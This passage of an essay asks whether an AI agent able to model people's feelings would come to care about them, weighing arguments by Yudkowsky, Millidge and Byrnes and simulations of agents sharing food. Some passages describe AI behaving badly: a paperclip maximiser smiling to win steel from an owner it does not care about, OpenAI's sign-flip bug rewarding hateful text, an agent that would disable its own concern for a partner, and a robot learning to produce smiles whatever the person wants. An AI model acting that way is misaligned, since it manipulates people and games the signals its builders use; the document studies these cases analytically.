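In the third study, a job candidate and a recruiter negotiated eight issues. The bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, and these values were reversed for holiday time. If they split both issues down the middle, each would get about 2,000 + 800 = 2,800 points. If each got their way on the issue they cared about more, both would get 4,000. To find this trade, a negotiator has to know what the other side values, but she doesn't have to want the other side to get it. Galinsky and colleagues conclude from the three studies that perspective-taking helps people find such gains and claim more for themselves, while empathy sometimes reduces their own profit.

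These studies show that understanding others helps people pursue their own ends, but they don't show that the successful negotiators lacked concern for the other side. Nobody measured that concern, and a deal over the petrol station benefited both parties. The instruction to imagine feelings may not have produced much concern, since McAuliffe's meta-analysis found that such instructions barely raise concern above its usual level. Buyers given this instruction may have done less well simply because they were thinking about the seller's sadness at leaving his business when they needed to learn that he wanted a job.

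Concern for an opponent can put a player at a disadvantage in a competitive game. Galinsky and colleagues cite an experiment by Batson and a colleague in which people who felt empathy for an opponent tended to cooperate even when they knew the opponent had already betrayed them. In Singer's experiment, by contrast, men responded less to the pain of a player who had treated them unfairly. Unfairness may prevent concern from forming more easily than it removes existing concern, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

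### Choosing whether to empathise

In *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, the psychologist Jamil Zaki argues that many failures of empathy come from people's motives rather than limits on their ability. He compares empathy to other emotions that people regulate for a purpose. They may work themselves up into anger before a confrontation, or let themselves feel sadder before asking for support. They may likewise seek out or avoid another person's feelings, with or without noticing that they are choosing.

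People avoid situations that would make them empathise when doing so would be expensive, painful or a handicap in competition. Lonely people pay closer attention to what others feel, and people who think empathy is common among their peers show more of it themselves, even towards outsiders. Zaki and two colleagues found that people were more willing to empathise if they believed they could develop empathy, especially when empathising was likely to be painful or the other person belonged to another group.

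Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, proposed that people also avoid empathy because it takes mental effort. Participants repeatedly chose between two decks of cards with photographs of people. For one deck, they had to describe the person's physical characteristics, and for the other, they had to try to feel empathy for the person and think about their feelings. Pacific Standard's *Empathy Is Too Much Work for Many of Us* reports that the 11 studies included 1,204 people. On average, participants chose the empathy deck 35 per cent of the time, according to TherapyToronto's *Study suggests people often avoid empathy because of the mental effort involved*.

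*Empathy Is Hard Work* reports that participants avoided the empathy deck even when the people in the photographs were happy and nobody asked for money. So they weren't just avoiding sadness or having to help. The avoidance disappeared when the experimenters increased people's confidence in their ability to empathise, which supports the idea that participants avoided empathy because they expected it to take effort.

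But describing someone's hair is easy, and people might prefer it to any harder task, even one unrelated to other people. The empathy deck also required people both to work out a feeling and to share it, so the result doesn't show which of these they wanted to avoid. Neuroscience News' *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others* reports later research by the same group, in which people also found compassion mentally taxing and were often unwilling to feel it. Cameron suggests that compassion may feel easier towards family.

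### A suppressed link or one made on demand

Understanding others moves people in some cases and not in others. This may be because noticing another's pain produces some concern by default, which rivalry, anger or self-interest can suppress. Alternatively, understanding may have no effect on what people want until something else, such as friendship or a sense of duty, gives them a reason to care.

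On the first view, knowing and caring are causally connected in most people and a further process disconnects them, while on the second they start out separate. A person's behaviour towards a rival can't settle this on its own. Suppose Anna has a welfare weight of −0.2 for a rival. She might have a weight of 0.3 for people in general, which rivalry lowers by 0.5, or she might start at 0 and rivalry might lower it by 0.2. Her choices would be the same either way. Only her treatment of someone towards whom she had no special motive would show where she started.

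Hein, Lamm and colleagues (2011), in *Skin Conductance Response to the Pain of Others Predicts Later Costly Helping*, came close to testing whether people are concerned for strangers by default. Twenty women could take painful shocks in place of another woman they did not know and did not expect to meet again. The other woman could not tell whether her shocks came from the participant or from a computer, so the participants had no reputation to protect. They still took the shocks on 54 per cent of the painful trials. Those whose skin had reacted more to the other woman's pain in an earlier session helped more often (r = 0.51). These results fit a default concern for strangers, but the participants had escaped the shocks only by drawing the shorter match, so some may have helped because they thought it fair to share the pain.

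Research on social exclusion also favours the first view. Lelieveld, Harris and van Dillen (2020), in *Jumping on the 'bad'wagon*, had people play a computer game with two other players. When one player left the other out, participants made a point of including the excluded player. They did this less when the excluder belonged to their own group and the excluded player didn't, even though the groups were arbitrary. In that case, participants who excluded the outsider more had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with cognitive control, so they may have been suppressing an impulse to include the outsider.

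The meta-analysis of group differences likewise found more activity in this region when people empathised with outsiders than with members of their own group. Gamble and colleagues also describe a control network that adjusts how much people share others' feelings according to the person and the situation. But people use cognitive control both to restrain themselves and to do difficult things, so more activity in response to outsiders could mean that they were holding back sympathy or that they were working to produce it. Cameron's findings make the second possibility plausible.

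Distracting people, for example by having them remember a long number, could help separate the two explanations because it leaves them less mental capacity for anything else.

| Situation | If concern is the default | If concern needs a further motive and effort |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger is in pain and the observer has no special reason to care | Some concern | Little or none |
| A rival is in pain and the observer is distracted | More concern than without distraction | No more than without distraction |
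| A friend is in pain and the observer is distracted | About as much as without distraction | Less than without distraction |

I think the existing evidence best fits a mixture of the two. People show some concern for a stranger whose trouble is obvious, as in Hein's experiment and the exclusion game, but they often need a reason to look for trouble they could easily ignore. If so, much of what looks like a lack of concern begins with a choice about what to think about. The distraction test would therefore have to check that distracted participants had still noticed how much pain the rival was in, as in the experiment proposed for psychopathic people.

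## Whether an artificial agent that models people would come to care

It is hard to tell whether concern for others is the default in people, because every adult has an evolved brain and years of upbringing. An artificial agent needn't have either, so we can ask whether its design alone would lead it to care. Three writers on AI agree that an agent could understand people very well without caring about them, but they disagree about whether some designs would produce a little concern anyway, and whether it would last.

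### Modelling a mind without sharing its state

In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human brains are too complicated for anyone to work out how they behave just by observing them, the way physicists worked out gravity. People instead simulate one another with their own similar brains, which Yudkowsky calls "empathy". By "sympathy" he means a further step from prediction to reinforcement, such as wincing when someone else winces. He suggests that evolution took this step because it was a short one. A mother who winces when her child does will help it in many kinds of trouble, whereas an abstract drive to give the child what it wants would first need a definition of wanting.

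A computer program need not share this limitation. It can model a person in a separate process, using different algorithms from its own if those predict the person better, and never mix the results with its own state. The program would then treat the person's mind as it treats any other hypothesis, though a larger one. It would not have to work to keep the person's desires apart from its own, as Anna's brain does with Ben's, because they would be separate from the start.

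Yudkowsky has in mind an agent that maximises expected utility. It weights the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. In his example, the agent's utility depends only on paperclips, but it still needs people's cooperation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a factory owner will hand over steel for 1,000 paperclips with a probability of 0.9 if the agent displays a smile and 0.4 if it doesn't.

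Smile: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 paperclips

No smile: 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 paperclips

The agent smiles. It uses what it knows about the owner's feelings to estimate the probabilities, but it gives those feelings no value of their own, so the totals would be the same even if giving up the steel made him miserable.

This is a good argument that a designer could, at least in principle, separate knowing from caring. It is less informative about agents that learn what to value from experience. Yudkowsky himself associates happiness with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, rather than with maximising expected utility.

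### When "my pain" and "your pain" look alike

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, agrees with Yudkowsky about utility maximisers. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, could simulate a person's mind perfectly and feel nothing about hurting that person. Millidge expects any sufficiently capable predictive system to learn to model minds, because this greatly improves its predictions, but he thinks the ability gives the system no motive. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about agents that have to learn which situations are rewarding.

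Such an agent can experience only a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet or imagine, so it needs a *reward model*, a learned part that predicts how rewarding a new situation will be. Millidge also assumes that the agent saves space by using the same concepts for itself and for others. Keeping the two entirely separate would take at least twice the memory and data, because the agent would need one concept for its own pain, another for other people's pain, and so on for everything else. Its internal description of Ben burning his hand will therefore resemble its description of burning its own. If the reward model makes similar predictions for similar descriptions, it will predict a negative reward when Ben is burned. The agent may then try to prevent the burn, even though all its actual rewards are selfish.

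On this theory, people should feel more for those who resemble them, and Millidge points out that they empathise less with species more distantly related to us. He explains psychopathy as a general fault in learning about rewards, which would fit the wider decision-making problems that Blair came to emphasise. Millidge also cites a brain-recording study in which Israeli and Palestinian adolescents responded at first to suffering on both sides, before their response to the other side's suffering fell. This suggests that concern is the default and people suppress it for outsiders. But an evolved mechanism for concern would produce the same sequence, so the study is not evidence that concern comes from a reward model overgeneralising.

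An AI's concern for people would depend on how similarly it represented their states and its own. Millidge thinks that training on human writing might make the representations more alike, while the lack of a human body might keep them different. He suggests that engineers could also edit the representations to make them more similar. This idea is related to self-other overlap training, which researchers have tried on language models.

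Even if value spreads from one person to another, it may attach to the wrong thing. One reader of Millidge's post objected that an agent modelling someone who likes chocolate would probably start to want chocolate for itself, just as Anna might want the slice of cake that Ben wants.

### Tofu and feta

Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, accepts that value can spread from self to other but thinks that learning soon removes it. For example, a child who loves tofu may like the look of feta because the two look alike, but this resemblance will stop mattering at the first bite. Similarly, "Me eating tofu" and "Ahmed eating tofu" are alike in some ways, but only the first tastes of anything to me, fills me up or requires me to chew. An agent must represent these differences to predict what will happen next, so its reward model can learn from them too.

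A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the correction works. Suppose the reward model predicts

reward = a × pain + b × (pain × self)

Here "pain" is 1 when someone is in pain, and "self" is 1 when that someone is the agent and 0 otherwise. So far the agent has experienced only its own pain, which brings a reward of −1. It has attributed this reward to pain in general, so a = −1 and b = 0. It therefore also predicts −1 for Ben's pain, and would do as much to prevent his pain as its own.

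Then Ben burns his hand and the agent suffers no penalty. The prediction error is 0 − (−1) = 1, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the agent raises a to −0.5. The next time the agent itself is hurt, it predicts −0.5 but receives −1, an error of −0.5. Both terms contributed to that prediction, so the agent lowers each by 0.25, giving a = −0.75 and b = −0.25. Each time this pair of experiences repeats, a shrinks by another quarter of its current size.

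| Times the agent has seen Ben hurt and then been hurt itself | a | b | Predicted reward for own pain | Predicted reward for Ben's pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −1.00 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −0.56 | −0.44 | −1.00 | −0.56 |
| 5 | −0.24 | −0.76 | −1.00 | −0.24 |
| 10 | −0.06 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.06 |

The agent's welfare weight for Ben is in effect the penalty it predicts for Ben's pain divided by the penalty it predicts for its own pain, and this falls from 1 towards 0. If the agent had used both terms from the start, it would have attributed the penalty for its own pain equally to each, and the weight would have started at 0.5. The agent gets no worse at recognising Ben's pain, because it has to recognise that pain to learn that it brings no penalty.

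Byrnes thinks the brain's representations of another person's happiness and one's own continue to overlap, but that this overlap has no effect on motivation. He calls the remaining ability "empathetic simulation" and says it can accompany any motive or none. One reader gave the example of a player who turns a losing game around at the last minute, pictures the opponent's dismay and chuckles at it.

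A value should carry over from one situation to a similar one only if the reason for it carries over too. Someone who enjoys the feel of a fork sliding into tofu has good reason to expect to enjoy the same feel with feta, but someone who only likes the taste of tofu does not. Seeing Ahmed punched may remind a callous person of being punched herself. But she dislikes being punched because it hurts her, and the punch to Ahmed doesn't hurt her, so her dislike shouldn't carry over.

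Byrnes had first raised the objection in the comments on Millidge's post, and Millidge agreed that the effect would probably disappear under strong optimisation. He still thought designers might be able to strengthen it. He also argued that people lose some empathy with experience, since those who see a lot of suffering tend to become less sensitive to it.

### What could stop the correction

Adults do care about one another, so if Byrnes is right, something must stop their brains from learning not to care. In the calculation, an agent that could not tell whose pain it was could not learn the second term, so the correction would fail. Byrnes doubts that a brain could keep this information out of its reward model, since it uses the information for so much else.

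The error may also be too harmless to be worth correcting. Many adults still tense up when they see someone punched in the stomach. Byrnes explains that tensing has almost no downside, so it is worth doing even if a sudden movement leads to a blow only 2 per cent of the time. The brain may therefore learn very little from these false alarms. This explains wincing better than sacrifice, because if someone takes another person's electric shocks through a similar error, the error is painful and there is much more reason to correct it.

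Other people's suffering may also actually harm the agent. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that young children depend heavily on other people's wellbeing. If the harm to the agent from Ben's pain is usually 0.4, the calculation settles at a = −0.4 and b = −0.6, and further learning won't remove the agent's aversion to Ben's pain. Byrnes replies that such kindness is a form of self-interest and lasts only as long as the dependence does. He compares it to being forbidden to drive as a child, which did not leave him feeling that driving was wrong once he was old enough.

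Learning might also stop too early. Byrnes stresses that people keep updating their desires throughout life, but many AI systems learn during training and then stay largely fixed. An agent that encountered only its own pain during training might keep treating Ben's pain as bad after deployment. That would be a kind of concern, though further training could remove it.

### An innate sympathy reward

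Byrnes's own explanation is that the human brain generates a real reward or penalty in response to how other people seem to feel. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into parts that learn, such as the cortex, and parts that are mostly innate, the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate parts produce the basic rewards, such as those for eating when hungry. But they don't have access to the concepts that the cortex learns, so they can't directly detect which pattern of activity means that a friend is sad.

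Byrnes suggests that innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". The brain then learns to switch it on for people who are not there. For a fraction of a second, the signal draws attention away from one's own bodily sensations, so any activity in the cortex that represents a feeling reflects how the other person seems to feel. Parts of the brain that have learned to recognise one's own feelings respond to this activity as they normally would, and so register the other person's distress. They learn only when one is attending to one's own body, so they don't learn to ignore this distress when one is not in pain oneself.

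An innate circuit then turns that distress into a reward or a penalty, depending on whether the brain classes the person as a friend or an enemy. The size depends on how important the encounter feels. A simplified version of the idea is

sympathy reward = friendliness × importance × how the other seems to feel

If Ben is a friend (1), the encounter matters moderately (0.5) and he seems to be in pain (−1), the product is −0.5. If he is an enemy (−1), the product is +0.5, and his pain is pleasant to the agent. Friendliness times importance works as a welfare weight. When Ben is a friend, his pain now brings a real penalty, so the reward model in the earlier calculation would settle at a = −0.5.

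In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls the friendly version of this "Sympathy Reward" and uses spiders to explain why it must respond to beliefs as well as sights. If the innate system penalised only the sight of a spider, a person could feel better by closing her eyes, and would soon learn not to worry about spiders she couldn't see. The brain has to generalise from visible spiders to hidden ones before it issues the penalty, so that believing a spider is behind her is unpleasant. In the same way, a friend's suffering can upset her even when the friend is far away.

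Sympathy Reward doesn't always lead to help. Someone can escape its penalty by relieving a friend's pain, but also by thinking about something else, deciding that the friend is fine, or seeing him as unimportant or an enemy. Zaki and Cameron studied these motives for avoiding empathy. Byrnes thinks people often face suffering anyway partly because they like to imagine that others will admire them for it, in which case a selfish-looking motive helps sustain the sympathetic one.

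The account fits Singer's finding that men responded less to an unfair player's pain, and evidence that some fans enjoy a rival's failure. But Byrnes built it to explain familiar social behaviour, so this fit supports it less than a successful new prediction would. He is confident about the innate detectors, but calls his specific proposals about social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best. He also says he doesn't know the location of the cells that distinguish friends from enemies. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a revised preprint, presents the proposal as a sketch that combines existing research.

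If Byrnes is right, simulating people would not be enough to make an artificial agent care about them. Its builders would have to add something that serves the same function as Sympathy Reward, as some designers of simple agents have tried to do.

### Mirror units in a small network

Millidge predicted that networks trained among other agents would develop "mirror neurons", which in animals respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another animal do the same thing. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for a similar pattern in small networks trained on a game called Frog and Toad. Both characters lose energy on rough ground and get stuck when they run out. Either can give up one unit of energy so that the other gains two. The game advances only if both characters move forward, so leaving Toad stuck also holds Frog back.

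The networks learned to choose Frog's next action by training on about six million game states. A hand-written rule had already labelled each state with approximately the best action, which was sometimes to help Toad. Wyrick trained networks with 50 settings and saved more than 3,500 snapshots. A unit's mirror score was the smaller of two increases in its average activity, one when Frog was in distress and the other when Toad was, so a unit that responded only to Toad would score zero. In one network, a unit's activity rose from 0.003 to 0.039 when Toad was in distress, and by slightly more when Frog was, so it scored about 0.037.

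Four units in the first layer of that network showed a clear mirror pattern. Wyrick traced their connections and found that they mainly fed a unit that made Frog leap ahead, which Wyrick interprets as self-preservation. One route to helping relied on units that distinguished Toad's distress from Frog's, and another combined those units with the mirror units. Wyrick calls the combined route a functional analogue of affective empathy. But shared representation was not the only thing that led Frog to help, since the other route did not use the mirror units.

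When both characters were in distress, the game gave them the same label, so the network could not easily distinguish them. This resembles the case of an agent that cannot learn whose pain it is. The mirror units and the unit that promoted leaping were most active when both were in distress. In this network, blurring self and other seems to have encouraged Frog to protect itself.

Mirror scores peaked early in training and then fell as the network's errors continued to shrink. This fits poorly with Millidge's expectation that sharing concepts is efficient, although some overlap remained. It also doesn't quite match Byrnes's prediction that the representations will keep overlapping while only the values attached to them separate.

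The study does not show where a motive to help might come from. The hand-written rule specified when Frog should help, and the networks learned to copy it without any rewards in the game. Even if Frog did pursue rewards, helping Toad would often be in its own interest, because Frog can't get far without him. A better test would give an agent only selfish rewards, let it watch others suffer at no loss to itself, and measure whether it kept helping as training continued. Switching off the mirror units would then show whether any helping depended on them.

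### Learning what someone wants from what they do

A machine can also learn people's preferences without having any feelings to extend to them. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation or action a value for that person. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with rewards and learns behaviour from them.

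*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes two reasons Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. One was to model how people and animals learn, and the other was to give an artificial agent a reward function that would make it successful at a task. A biologist who infers a bee's goals does not plan to collect nectar, but an artificial driver that learns from a human driver may adopt that person's goals.

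Behaviour alone does not settle what someone wants. Suppose Ben chooses tea over coffee on 73 per cent of mornings. A common model of imperfect choice is

probability of tea = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × d))

where d is how much more he values tea than coffee and β is how consistently he acts on his preferences. To get 73 per cent, β × d must be about 1. Ben may like tea a little more and choose fairly consistently (d = 1, β = 1), or like it a lot more and be careless (d = 2, β = 0.5). He may even prefer coffee and systematically choose the wrong drink (d = −1, β = −1). *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem as ill-posed for this reason, and explains that different methods add different criteria for choosing among the possible answers.

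Most methods assume that people choose roughly what is best for them, which excludes the perverse coffee lover. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that this assumption is a poor one for someone still learning how to get what he wants. They prove that a program can recover such a learner's preferences under some conditions, but that no such guarantee is possible under others. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, had already shown that a program could accurately infer the preferences of an agent that pursued them badly, and then find better ways to satisfy them.

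Even a correct estimate of how much Ben values tea doesn't contain a welfare weight, so the program can ignore the estimate, or use it either to bring him tea or to annoy him by hiding the tea. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that useful AI systems must "understand and act in accordance with" people's values and preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning can provide the understanding, but someone still has to give the program a reason to act in accordance with those preferences.

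### The right preferences with the wrong sign

In 2019, a programming error at OpenAI caused a language model to work against the preferences it was supposed to satisfy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how the researchers trained a reward model on people's judgements of text, and then trained a language model to produce text that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from natural language. In simplified form, it was meant to maximise

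predicted approval − penalty for unnatural text

A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals evidently left the penalty working as intended, so that the model was maximising

−predicted approval − penalty for unnatural text

The model therefore wrote fluent text that people would hate. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

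The same project also produced a more ordinary failure. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that the people judging summaries preferred sentences copied straight from the original, because the researchers had asked them only to ensure accuracy. The model learned to copy, which satisfied the judges' preferences, but these weren't the preferences OpenAI wanted it to learn. After the sign error, by contrast, the output was worse because the reward model was accurate about what people disliked. A less accurate reward model would probably have led to less offensive text.

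The reward model only predicted people's ratings, and a torturer knows far more than that about his prisoner. Still, the error reversed how the system used people's judgements without changing what it had learned about them. Mathematically, this was like changing a welfare weight from 1 to −1.

A reward model's preferences can also reverse because of its training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports fine-tuning reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, medicine or finance, to test whether harmful content would invert their preferences. The effect was much smaller in language models trained on the same pairs. Unlike in OpenAI's case, the training changed the learned preferences themselves, so correcting a sign in the code would not repair them.

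## Artificial agents built with and without the motive

OpenAI's sign error reversed the link between people's preferences and a system's goal. Other researchers have built agents with and without such a link and tested whether one agent would feed another.

### Eating or passing

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built agents that try to keep their energy near a set point, as an animal keeps its body temperature steady. An agent's *drive*, D, measures how far its energy is from the set point. The agent receives a reward when D falls and a penalty when D rises, so it learns to eat when hungry.

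The simplest task imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes some to its partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy turns low with probability 0.1 per step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

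Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor.

| Condition | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive adds to its own |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

In the last two conditions, the possessor's drive is

D = D_self + w × D_partner, with w = 0.5

so it counts its partner's hunger half as much as its own.

An agent's drive is about 3.00 when its energy is low and 0.05 when it is high, a difference of roughly 2.94. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and its partner's is low. If the possessor eats, its own energy stays high and nothing changes. If it passes the food, it runs a 0.1 risk of becoming hungry, which costs 0.29 on average, but its partner recovers. Looking only one step ahead, passing is worth

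Without coupling: −0.29

With coupling: (0.5 × 2.94) − 0.29 = 1.18

The uncoupled possessor therefore eats although it isn't hungry, and the coupled one passes the food. When both agents are hungry, the coupled possessor feeds itself first, because eating lowers its drive by 2.94 and passing by only 1.47.

After training, the agents behaved much as this calculation suggests. Uncoupled possessors rarely passed food, even when they could see that their partner was hungry, and episodes stayed short. Coupled possessors kept both agents alive. Those that couldn't see their partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it, because they had learned only that passing tended to lower their drive. Those that could see it were better at passing food when the partner was hungry.

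The possessor in the affective condition is a rare clear case of an agent that gives weight to its partner's welfare but has no information about how the partner is doing. As a result, it is generous but wasteful.

### Reading a partner's expression

In these first experiments, the program either gave the possessor its partner's energy level or added the partner's drive to the possessor's own. Yoshida and Man then made the possessor infer the partner's state. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. Both agents had the same network because Yoshida and Man assumed that members of a species show their feelings in similar ways.

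The possessor could sense its own energy and its own expression, so it trained a second network, the *self-decoder*, to infer its energy from its expression. It then applied the self-decoder to its partner's expression. If the possessor had shown a certain expression when its own energy was −0.6, it would infer that a partner with that expression was also at −0.6.

This is a simple form of simulation. The possessor needs no theory of its partner, but it relies on the partner being built like itself and would misread one whose expressions worked differently. The result is only a number, and the possessor has no pretend wish for food comparable to the one Anna has when she imagines wanting to leave the party.

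Yoshida and Man tested the decoder in a row of five squares, with the partner stuck at one end and the food at the other. The possessor had to fetch the food and carry it to the partner. Energy was now continuous, with a set point of 0. It fell by 0.003 per step and rose by 0.1 with each portion, and the drive was the square of the energy. An episode ended when either agent's energy left the range from −1 to 1. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived, over 20 runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

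| | Decoding only | Coupling only | Decoding and coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | 342 ± 36 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Untrained decoder | 295 ± 26 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,182 ± 791 |

("Coupling only" means that the decoded energy affected the possessor's drive, but the possessor could not use it directly to choose its actions.)

A partner that starts at the set point and gets no food will reach −1 after 1 ÷ 0.003, or about 333 steps. The figure of 342 is close to this, so the uncoupled possessor apparently let its partner starve while reading the hunger in the partner's expression. With coupling and the same kind of decoder, survival lasted about eight times as long.

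Yoshida and Man were surprised that coupled agents with an untrained decoder, which is a random network, still survived much longer than uncoupled agents (bottom row). This did not happen in the simpler food-sharing task, and they suspect that continuous energy levels are part of the reason. Perhaps a random network's output still varies smoothly with the partner's energy. Feeding the partner would then happen to lower the possessor's drive in some runs, and the possessor would learn to do it. In other runs, feeding would raise the drive, giving the possessor a reason to keep its partner hungry. The very wide intervals fit a mixture of long and short runs, but nobody has tested this explanation.

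The decoding agents did not come to care about their partners by default, which Millidge thinks some agents might do. They are a poor test of his idea, though, because they received their own energy level and their partner's as separate inputs and could easily learn that only their own mattered.

### Cutting the link

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) repeated the comparison with an agent that learns nothing. Sanyal wrote its rules by hand so that every choice could be traced. The agent predicts how each possible course of action would change its own internal state and picks the one with the best result. Its partner's hunger affects that choice only if a coupling adds it to the agent's own distress.

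In the one-step version, the possessor has one item of food and an energy of 0.55, and its partner has an energy of 0.20. If the possessor eats the food, it ends at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19. If it passes the food, they end at 0.54 and 0.44. The food adds 0.25 to the energy of whoever gets it, and the possessor switches from eating to passing only when the coupling reaches about 0.91, which means counting its partner's hunger almost as much as its own. In Yoshida and Man's first task, a coupling just above 0.1 would be enough for a well-fed possessor looking one step ahead to pass the food, because it gives up so little.

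Sanyal's second task puts the food at one end of a corridor, the partner at the other and a hazard in between. Uncoupled agents fetched the food, ate it and stayed idle while the partner's energy fell to 0.02, whether or not they had access to the partner's energy. Coupled agents carried the food across and handed it over at the ninth step. This left them with less energy (0.605 instead of 0.745) and their partner with more (0.27).

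Switching off the coupling in a helpful agent stopped it from helping, even though its planning and possible actions were unchanged. Feeding the coupling a false reading of the partner's energy also stopped the helping, while a sham alteration had no effect. These lesions are much more precise than the brain injuries that Lockwood's group studied, because each changes a single known connection.

Coupling did not always produce help. Sanyal varied the *metabolic load*, which is how much energy the agents use to live and move and how much they get from food. Under a low load, the agent rescued its partner at every coupling tested from 0.25 to 1. Under a medium or high load, it never did, even at 1. An observer who saw only the high-load runs could not tell an agent that weighs its partner's hunger equally with its own from one that ignores it.

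### Was the result built in?

Neither experiment gave its uncoupled agents a direct reason to help, so their failure to help is unsurprising. Sanyal acknowledges that when the coupling is zero, information about the partner cannot affect the agent's score. That agent's failure to help confirms that the program works as written. As Sanyal also says, it does not show that agents in general need coupling in order to help.

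The result is a little less trivial in Yoshida and Man's agents, because a learning agent might discover an indirect reason to help. The partner's death ended the episode for both agents. In a third task, both agents roamed an open field, and an occasional accident left one unable to move until the other fed it, so an agent that let its partner starve lost a possible rescuer. Uncoupled agents still did not learn to share.

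But these selfish reasons were weak. The agents were rewarded when their drive fell, so the gains from eating and the losses from getting hungry again roughly cancelled over time, and a comfortable agent earned almost nothing by living longer. Each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, so it rarely needed its partner. The agents also discounted the future by 1 per cent per step, so a reward 500 steps away was worth less than a hundredth of an immediate one. A more patient agent that needed its partner more often might well have learned to feed it.

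The experiments are better evidence that knowing what another wants and caring about it can be built separately. Yoshida and Man gave the same kind of decoder to agents with and without coupling, and only the coupled agents fed their partners. The uncoupled agents had learned to recognize hunger from their own, which they were strongly motivated to relieve, but they were not motivated to relieve their partner's. So an agent can use itself as a model for another without caring about the other, at least when all it learns is a single number. Someone who shares Hare's view could still say that these agents never fully represented what their partner wanted.

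### If the agent could look away

A coupled agent feeds its partner to lower its own drive, which looks more like personal distress than empathic concern. Batson distinguished the two by testing whether people still helped when they could leave instead, but neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal gave their agents a way to stop sensing the partner.

Suppose the partner's energy in the grid task is −0.8. Its drive is then 0.64, which adds 0.32 to the possessor's drive at w = 0.5. One portion of food would raise the partner's energy to −0.7 and lower that contribution to 0.245, a reduction of 0.075. If the possessor could also close its eyes, the formula for the drive suggests that the effect would depend on the value used in place of the missing reading of the partner's energy.

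| What the drive uses for an unseen partner | Immediate relief from looking away | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, as if the partner were fine | 0.32 | Look away at once |
| The last reading | None | Feed the partner until it looks well, then stop looking |
| An estimate that falls as time passes | None | Keep feeding the partner |

Only the third agent would pass something like Batson's test, and only if it could not tamper with the estimate. In Yoshida and Man's first experiments, the program computed the coupled drive from the partner's real energy, so the possessor could not have reduced that drive by looking away from its partner.

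Sanyal's lesion raises the same problem more sharply. If the agent had a switch that turned off its own coupling, it would probably use it rather than make the tiring walk down the corridor, because its planner scores only the agent's own predicted state and the switch would remove the distress immediately. An agent that judged its options by how the partner would actually fare would not use the switch, because doing so would let the partner starve. If neither agent could reach the switch, both would carry food down the corridor.

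### Putting another's good in the objective

Some designs make others' outcomes part of the agent's goal. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), an agent values a situation partly by how good it would find that situation if it traded places with another agent. This method had fewer bad side effects than ordinary learning in two small grid worlds, one where the agent could injure others and one where it could hoard resources. The method resembles that of Hare's lecturer, except that the designers programmed the agent to do the adding-up. The agent also judges the other's position by its own values, so it would make the toddler's mistake with the doll whenever their tastes differed.

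An *assistance game* is meant to avoid that mistake. A person and a robot share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those are. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed such a design in 2016, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), Albarracin, Pae and colleagues describe the robot as inferring a human reward function that "it is defined to share".

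Suppose a robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that Ben wants tea and a 30 per cent chance that he wants coffee. The right drink is worth 1 to him, the wrong one −1, and having to answer a question −0.1.

Make tea: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4

Ask, then make the right drink: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

The robot asks Ben about his preferences because it is motivated to satisfy them. A program that only inferred his preferences, with no stake in whether they were satisfied, would have no reason to ask.

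This robot has no interests of its own to weigh against Ben's. Like any program that infers preferences from behaviour, it can still serve him badly if it misreads his choices. Assuming that a robot shares Ben's goal also doesn't explain how to build one that does. If the builders train it on a sign of Ben's satisfaction, such as his smile, it may learn to make him smile whether or not he is satisfied.

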